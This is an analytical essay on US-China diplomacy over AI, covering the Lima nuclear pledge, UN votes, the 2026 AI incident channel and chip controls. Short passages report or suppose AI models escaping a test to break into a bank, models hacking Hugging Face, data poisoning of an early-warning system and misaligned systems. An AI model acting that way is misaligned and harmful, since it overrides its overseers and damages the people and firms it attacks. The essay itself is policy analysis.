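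His account explains Beijing's reluctance better than its change of mind. Neither government announced a concession in return. In Lima, Xi attacked the "small yard, high fences" policy, and Biden said that the United States would continue to protect its advanced technology. In July, China had made arms control talks depend on Taiwan, yet four months later it accepted the pledge with that dispute unresolved. This is some evidence for the claim in "Competition Without Catastrophe" that Washington can refuse to trade concessions and still get cooperation, at least when Beijing has to give up little.

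### What the wording permits

The Lima statement covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. The 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the Pentagon's public statement of nuclear policy, is broader. It promises to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing or carrying out a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons.

Suppose a country's early-warning center uses an AI system to combine data from satellites and radars. The system reports 20 incoming missiles and recommends an immediate strike on the attacker's remaining launch sites. Because the first warheads could land within half an hour, the officers pass the report on without examining the sensor data. The president, who has six minutes to decide, reads a one-page summary and approves the strike.

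The Lima statement allows all of this because a human made the decision. But the president knew only what the system had reported and chose from the options it recommended. If the report was wrong, human control over the final decision would not have prevented a nuclear war.

Even a very accurate system could mislead a president, because real attacks are so rare. If the system caught every attack but raised a false alarm on one day in 10,000, and a real attack came on one day in a million, then a million days would bring about 100 false alarms and one true one. Any particular alarm would have about a 1 percent chance of being real. An alarm is more likely to be real during a crisis, when an attack is more likely, but nobody can say exactly how much more.

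RSIS gives reasons to doubt that such a system would be this accurate. Developers have little data to train or test it on, and good results in simulations may not carry over to real operations. An adversary could tamper with the training data so that the system ignores certain threats. Officers under pressure may also trust a machine's recommendation too readily because it seems more objective than a colleague's judgment.

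People have caught errors in missile warnings before. In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported five American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged the report a false alarm. Petrov had no authority to launch missiles, and his job was to inform the people who did. A government could therefore replace an officer like him with software and still keep the Lima pledge.

The American policy would require a human to stay involved in critical work of that kind. That is an advantage, but the phrase "in the loop" does not specify how much time the officer must have or whether they must check the warning against data that the AI has not processed. However, not every use of AI in early warning is dangerous. A system that recognized a faulty sensor could prevent a false alarm, and faster analysis could give a president more time to think.

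The Lima pledge seems to exclude a system that would choose to launch by itself. It is less clear whether the pledge excludes an automatic system that leaders switch on during a crisis, so that computers can retaliate if a first strike kills everyone in command. Because the pledge doesn't define its terms, one government might say that a human made the decision by switching the system on, while another might say that no human controlled the launch.

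### Is the pledge trivial?

One objection to the agreement is that neither government was planning to let AI launch nuclear weapons. Sullivan acknowledged in Lima that the agreement did not arise from fear that either country was about to hand over control, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Biden, Xi agree they won't give AI control over nuclear weapons* (2024). In 2026 he told The Wire China that the pledge was "the lowest of low hanging fruit". Joe Wang, a former National Security Council staff member, had said before the Woodside summit that "even the craziest dictator" could probably agree to such a pledge.

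Defenders answer that China had never made this statement before, as NHPR's *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI* (2024) noted, and had passed up a chance to do so only two months earlier. Sullivan also told The Wire China that an American and a Chinese leader had never before addressed nuclear risk reduction so clearly, or AI risk in a concrete application. His claim about AI holds up better than his claim about nuclear risk, which is too strong. In June 1998, Bill Clinton and Jiang Zemin announced that their countries would not aim strategic nuclear weapons at each other, a promise that was also hard to verify.

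The long negotiation shows how hard it was to get Beijing to agree with Washington, but it is weak evidence that the pledge lowers the chance of war. If both leaders would have kept control of the decision to use nuclear weapons anyway, the immediate reduction in risk is close to zero. The pledge could matter more later, if military planners want to automate more of the process because weapons are faster, and officials need a public commitment to cite when opposing this.

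Sullivan mainly defends the agreement as a precedent. He wants a series of further steps, with help from Track 2 talks between experts outside government, though he thinks the presidents themselves will have to agree to them. But the first step was unusually easy to trust without inspections, because leaders rarely want to give a machine their own power to decide. Rules for early-warning software would reduce more of the risk in the example above, but they would be harder to trust, because a general might believe that such software makes the country safer, and the other side could not see whether anyone was using it.

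### The votes at the United Nations

On December 1, 2025, the UN General Assembly adopted its first resolution on AI in nuclear command and control, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025). The Assembly took note of the Lima statement and urged other countries to make similar ones, so the pledge served as a precedent, at least on paper. But the Assembly also demanded human control and oversight of the whole command, control and communications system, and urged nuclear-armed states to publish policies that put this into practice.

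The vote was 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions, according to RSIS. No nuclear-armed state voted in favor. The United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea voted against, and China, India and Pakistan abstained.

| Text | What must stay under human control | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| American, British and French commitment, 2022 | Actions critical to informing and executing the decision | Made the commitment | Did not join |
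| Seoul summit text, September 2024 | Actions concerning nuclear weapons use | Endorsed | Did not endorse |
| Lima statement, November 2024 | The decision to use nuclear weapons | Affirmed | Affirmed |
| General Assembly resolution, December 2025 | Command, control and communications systems as a whole | Voted against | Abstained |

China has accepted only the narrowest of these texts, but scope may not always have been its reason for declining the others. In 2023 Tong Zhao, a scholar at the Carnegie Endowment, told Breaking Defense that Beijing was trying to counterbalance American efforts to set standards for military AI. That could explain why China did not endorse the Seoul text, regardless of its wording.

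The American vote did not withdraw the Lima pledge. The United States, Britain and France said they could not support the resolution because it ignored the potential benefits of AI in these systems, and China gave similar reasons for abstaining. Russia argued that the nuclear-armed states should discuss the matter among themselves first. The Trump administration also objected more broadly to international rules on AI. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, it opposed a separate resolution on military AI, which passed by 167 to 5, and warned of a "global governance regime" with centralized control over the technology. The United Nations record shows that China neither opposed that resolution nor abstained.

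Like the 2024 resolutions on AI, this one is not binding. The Observer Research Foundation's *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026) considers it limited by great-power rivalry and by the divide between countries with nuclear weapons and those without. The Assembly put the subject on the agenda for its 2026 session. At a conference in early December 2026, the 75 countries that have ratified the treaty banning nuclear weapons called for human control over the weapons because of the risks from AI. The nuclear powers did not attend, according to Periódico Zócalo's *Piden 75 países mantener bajo control humano las armas nucleares*.

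## Has the approach outlasted the Biden administration?

The Trump administration has kept parts of the approach, but there is little sign that it was following Campbell and Sullivan. Official talks with China on AI lapsed after the Geneva meeting in May 2024 and resumed only in September 2026, when the two governments also agreed to set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. By then Trump had loosened the chip controls. He also gave more priority to trade and less to allies than Campbell and Sullivan had advised.

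### Twenty-eight months without talks

Trade dominated the relationship in 2025. Trump announced tariffs of 145 percent on Chinese goods but soon backed down, while China restricted exports of rare earths, a group of metals that chipmakers need. Sullivan told The Wire China that opening with such high tariffs signaled no restraint, so Chinese leaders felt they had to retaliate forcefully and came away believing they had the upper hand. He admitted that the Biden administration had been too slow to develop other sources of rare earths.

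When Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, the two presidents agreed that their governments would hold a dialogue on AI, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson said in Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The dialogue began on September 20, when Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng discussed AI during trade negotiations in New York, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). China's commerce ministry called this the first AI dialogue under the two countries' "economic and trade consultation mechanism", Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reported.

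Diplomats and security officials led both delegations in Geneva, but in New York the people discussing AI risk were also negotiating tariffs. This makes it easier for either side to trade a concession on one for a concession on the other, which Campbell and Sullivan had wanted to rule out. Neither government has announced such a bargain.

### What the governments agreed in Washington

Xi came to the White House on September 24. That morning Trump posted that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed. A few hours later, Xi stood beside him and said that both countries had a responsibility to keep AI "always under human control". The two governments had reversed positions since Geneva, where the Americans had raised the danger of runaway AI and the Chinese had shown little interest.

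Trump's post did not accurately reflect his administration's diplomacy. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, reports that Bessent had already proposed that the two governments notify each other of AI incidents affecting national security. According to the Chinese readout, which Stan (2026) quotes in *‘Always under human control’*, Trump told Xi that the two countries should strengthen cooperation on AI.

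The White House released its list of results late the next evening. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the governments would create a communication channel for incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on AI's risks and benefits, with the next meeting due by November. The Trump administration calls AI in general "super intelligence", so the dialogue isn't limited to machines that surpass humans.

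China's readout of the leaders' talks was less specific. Xi said the two sides could continue their dialogue, exchange views on AI's risks and benefits, and jointly prevent its misuse. Both governments then confirmed the incident channel and promised to work faster on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

The published terms leave the channel's most important details open. If a Chinese company's model escaped from a test and broke into a Singapore bank's computer systems, they do not specify whether this would count as an incident, how soon Beijing would have to warn Washington, or how much it would have to disclose. In mid-November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that neither government had explained who would staff the channel or what would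 follow an alert.

The AI channel is more like a hotline than the Incidents at Sea Agreement, because the two governments can use it to report accidents but have not promised to avoid causing them.

### Did the November round take place?

Bessent said on November 10 that the presidents' next meeting, in Shenzhen, would advance the dialogue. He expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen for an hour on November 19, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders.

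Accounts of the result differ. Bessent said the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Trump told reporters that he and Xi had agreed to write AI safety rules together, according to the Russian state agency Sputnik's *特朗普表示与习近平主席就制定人工智能领域的共同安全措施达成一致* (2026). The Chinese readout, in Yang and Wang's *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (2026) for the state news agency Xinhua, mentions neither agreement. In it, Xi calls for the two countries to coordinate against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control, and the two sides agree to draw up an action plan for their overall relationship.

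If Beijing confirmed the commitment Bessent described, it would go well beyond the Lima statement. But Bessent described it in two ways, first as covering "any military decisions" and then as covering major military operations. A drone that picks its own target would break the broader promise but might not break the narrower one. The two governments published nearly the same sentence about nuclear weapons after Lima but did not publish matching statements after Shenzhen, so Bessent's description is much weaker evidence of a shared commitment than the Lima statements were.

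Neither Bessent's interview nor the Chinese readout mentions a separate session of the dialogue. The presidents discussed AI in November, but there is no sign that technical experts met or exchanged testing methods, and neither government has published anything from such a session. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

### Where the record matches the 2019 essay

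The dialogue, the incident channel and the work on military communications all look like things Campbell and Sullivan wanted, as does the decision to pursue them while the two countries compete. Bessent said in November that the agreement on military AI would stand regardless of the race for AI supremacy, a claim similar to Sullivan's in Lima.

But the Trump administration had more immediate reasons to act. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Bessent has also warned of "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. In September the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic asked the United Nations Security Council for international rules, including shared reporting of incidents, though Bessent had raised his notification plan with the Chinese a few days earlier. These events could have led officials who had never read the 2019 essay to conclude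 that they needed a way to reach Beijing quickly.

The trade truce is another explanation. According to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026), the earlier summits of 2026 also produced a plan to cut tariffs on $30 billion of goods and extended the truce to January 10, 2027. Two presidents who meet three times in seven months need things to agree on, and a channel for AI incidents requires few concessions from either side.

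The Chinese side has moved toward one of the essay's ideas by accepting some competition in the relationship. At Woodside in 2023, Beijing objected to describing the relationship as a competition. In the full Chinese readout of the September talks, published in Yicai's *习近平同美国总统特朗普会谈* (2026), Xi described a relationship with cooperation as its main part and competition kept within limits. This reverses the order that Campbell and Sullivan recommended to Washington, which was to compete first and then offer to cooperate.

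### Where it departs

Sullivan told The Wire China that Trump sees China "through an economic lens, not through a strategic lens" and believes big countries should make deals with one another while the rest do as they are told. During the transition, Sullivan had thought Trump might seek something like a grand bargain, which he and Campbell had rejected in 2019. Trump has not conceded China a sphere of influence, but the magazine, citing the New York Times, reported that he postponed an arms sale to Taiwan out of concern that it would upset Xi before Trump's trip to Beijing.

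Allies have also lost influence. Sullivan acknowledged that most of the groupings Biden built in Asia still exist, but he thought Washington now sends their members a different signal. When China punished Japan over its prime minister's remarks about Taiwan, Trump, by Sullivan's account, offered to calm the Japanese down instead of backing them. Sullivan is defending his own record against a president from the other party, so his reading of Trump's motives deserves some caution, but the arms sale was postponed whatever the motive.

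The Trump administration departed most clearly from the approach when it lifted a restriction on selling Nvidia's H200, a powerful AI chip, to China. It had at first kept the restriction, which was already in place. Sullivan said the chip belongs inside the "small yard" of restricted technologies because a shortage of computing power is the main obstacle for Chinese AI developers. By selling it, he said, "we're essentially solving China's problem for it".

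The sales may have helped China less than he feared. In November, Bessent reported that Chinese companies had ordered few H200s, still the most advanced chip they could buy with a license. He thought China was holding back to develop its own chips, and was probably many years behind.

The Commerce Department then moved in the opposite direction, announcing further restrictions on November 16 on China's access to advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centers. Export controls alone leave a large gap because a Chinese company that cannot import chips can rent access to them in another country and train its model there. According to AsiaOne, Bessent said after the Shenzhen summit that Washington had curtailed this remote access.

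Campbell and Sullivan's approach would allow tightening controls just before a summit, but another likely explanation for the restrictions is the scandal at Nvidia. Jensen Huang had resigned as chief executive shortly before, over a relationship with an alleged Chinese spy. After the scandal, Bessent and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had openly differed over chip restrictions.

These events also bear on whether chip controls undercut diplomacy. Talks resumed after Washington loosened the controls, which fits Sebastian Mallaby's argument. But the trade truce and alarm about hacking could also have brought Beijing back. And Xi called for coordination on AI safety three days after Washington announced the new restrictions. That is only one remark, though, and a Chinese refusal to hold the next round of talks would be stronger evidence that the controls do undercut diplomacy.

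### Sullivan and Campbell since leaving office

Sullivan restated his strategy in the May/June 2026 issue of *Foreign Affairs*. In *The Tech High Ground* (2026), Sullivan argues that the United States and China have been running different races. Americans try to make each breakthrough first, while Chinese leaders concentrate on production, scale and control of materials that other countries need. He proposes four aims:

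- rebuilding American industry so that it can produce advanced technology at scale
- adapting the armed forces quickly enough to deter a war over Taiwan
- spreading American digital systems and standards abroad
- keeping relations with China stable enough for the two countries to cooperate

He calls the last of these a "core pillar" because, as he and Campbell argued in 2019, the two countries have to live with each other. He still puts pressure before talks, since he expects greater technological strength to give Washington more leverage in negotiations on risk. But he says that no formula can set the balance between competition and cooperation, and that policymakers will need some trial and error.

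In the article, he explains better than he did in 2024 what the United States is competing for. He writes that an American lead would be a failure if it did not make Americans more secure or give them greater opportunity. He endorses criteria for choosing strategic industries, such as whether the country could rebuild an industry quickly in a crisis. But for AI he asks for a "sustainable lead" without saying how large it must be, so the gap in the 2019 essay remains. He describes relaxing the chip controls as giving up a decisive advantage. He rejects the argument that the controls drove China to build its own chip industry, because Chinese leaders had made that a priority before the controls existed.

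Campbell has written less about AI. His best-known argument since leaving office is for "allied scale", which he and Rush Doshi made in *Foreign Affairs*. As Sullivan summarizes it, the United States and its partners would coordinate their industrial strategies so that one country's investments strengthen the whole group. This develops the 2019 essay's case for relying on allies, and it is hard to reconcile with Trump's preference for dealing with Xi alone. The argument does not cover what Washington should ask of Beijing on AI.

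### Why arms control is not enough

In his January 2026 essay on AI risk, Sullivan accepts arms control as a useful precedent because rival powers managed a dangerous technology even at the height of the Cold War. He then gives five reasons why AI needs more than arms control.

An AI agreement would be harder to verify than a limit on missiles, whose silos analysts can count in satellite photographs. If both governments promised not to train a model that could shut down a power grid, inspectors could find a data center but might not be able to tell whether its chips were training such a model or a translation system. Even with a copy of the finished model, they could only test it, and a poor test might miss the ability. Sullivan's point applies less to chips, which are physical objects. The export controls he defends assume that officials can keep track of them. A limit on computing power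 would therefore be easier to check than a limit on what models can do.

AI also mixes civilian and military uses more thoroughly than nuclear technology does. Inspectors can distinguish power-plant fuel, usually enriched to about 5 percent, from weapons uranium, enriched to around 90 percent, but no such measurement separates a model that repairs software from one that attacks it. According to Roytburg, Hugging Face's chief executive told the Security Council that the company had tried to use closed American models to defend itself against OpenAI's models, but their safeguards blocked the work. The company used an open Chinese model instead.

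Arms control deals mainly with threats from one state to another, but a terrorist group could use an AI model to design a biological weapon, and no treaty between Washington and Beijing would bind that group. A misaligned system, one that pursues aims its developers did not intend, could cause harm without any enemy. The risk of such an accident makes diplomacy easier in some ways, because both governments would want to prevent it.

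The fourth difference is that private companies build American AI. The people who would know about a lost Air Force warhead already work for the government, but if a model misbehaves in a company's laboratory, officials can't warn Beijing until someone at the company tells them. The new incident channel will therefore depend on what companies have to report to the US government.

Finally, nobody knows how capable AI will become. Nuclear negotiators knew roughly what a warhead could do, so a cap on the number of warheads stayed useful for years. The US and China could agree to notify each other before any training run that uses more than a certain amount of computing. But if researchers then found a way to build an equally capable model with a tenth as much, the most dangerous models could fall below the threshold. The governments would have to keep revising the rule. They might also disagree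 about whether it needed revising, since some experts expect AI to take decades to spread and others expect superintelligence within a few years.

Sullivan does not draft an agreement that would solve these problems. The problems seem to make modest exchanges more practical than a treaty with fixed limits, at least at first. Two governments can share testing methods or warn each other about a dangerous model without proving what they have in their own data centers. Bessent's plans for the dialogue are similar, though he has not said that he took them from Sullivan.

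### Has Beijing changed its mind about loss of control?

Xi has gone further in public than his officials did in Geneva. He spoke of human control at both the Washington and Shenzhen summits and applied it to AI as a whole, not only to nuclear weapons as in Lima.

It is less clear whether this has changed what Beijing will accept in negotiations. Roytburg points out that Xi's words in Washington nearly repeated what speakers had told the Security Council the day before, and let China look responsible while Trump resisted safeguards. Looser chip controls were still among Xi's main requests that week. In the same readout that called for human control, he said the two countries should not "guard against each other", which was very likely a complaint about the chip controls.

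China is also building support elsewhere. In July 2026 it launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization with 29 countries, none of them a major Western democracy. Pakistan, a founding member, told the Security Council that safety measures must not become a way of denying countries technology.

Chinese leaders can sincerely fear runaway AI and still want more chips. They may even believe that falling behind is the greater danger, as many American officials do. Xi's remarks about human control do not commit his negotiators to anything specific. If Beijing used the new channel to report a serious failure in a Chinese model, that would be stronger evidence of its concern, because it would be giving up some secrecy without getting any chips in return.
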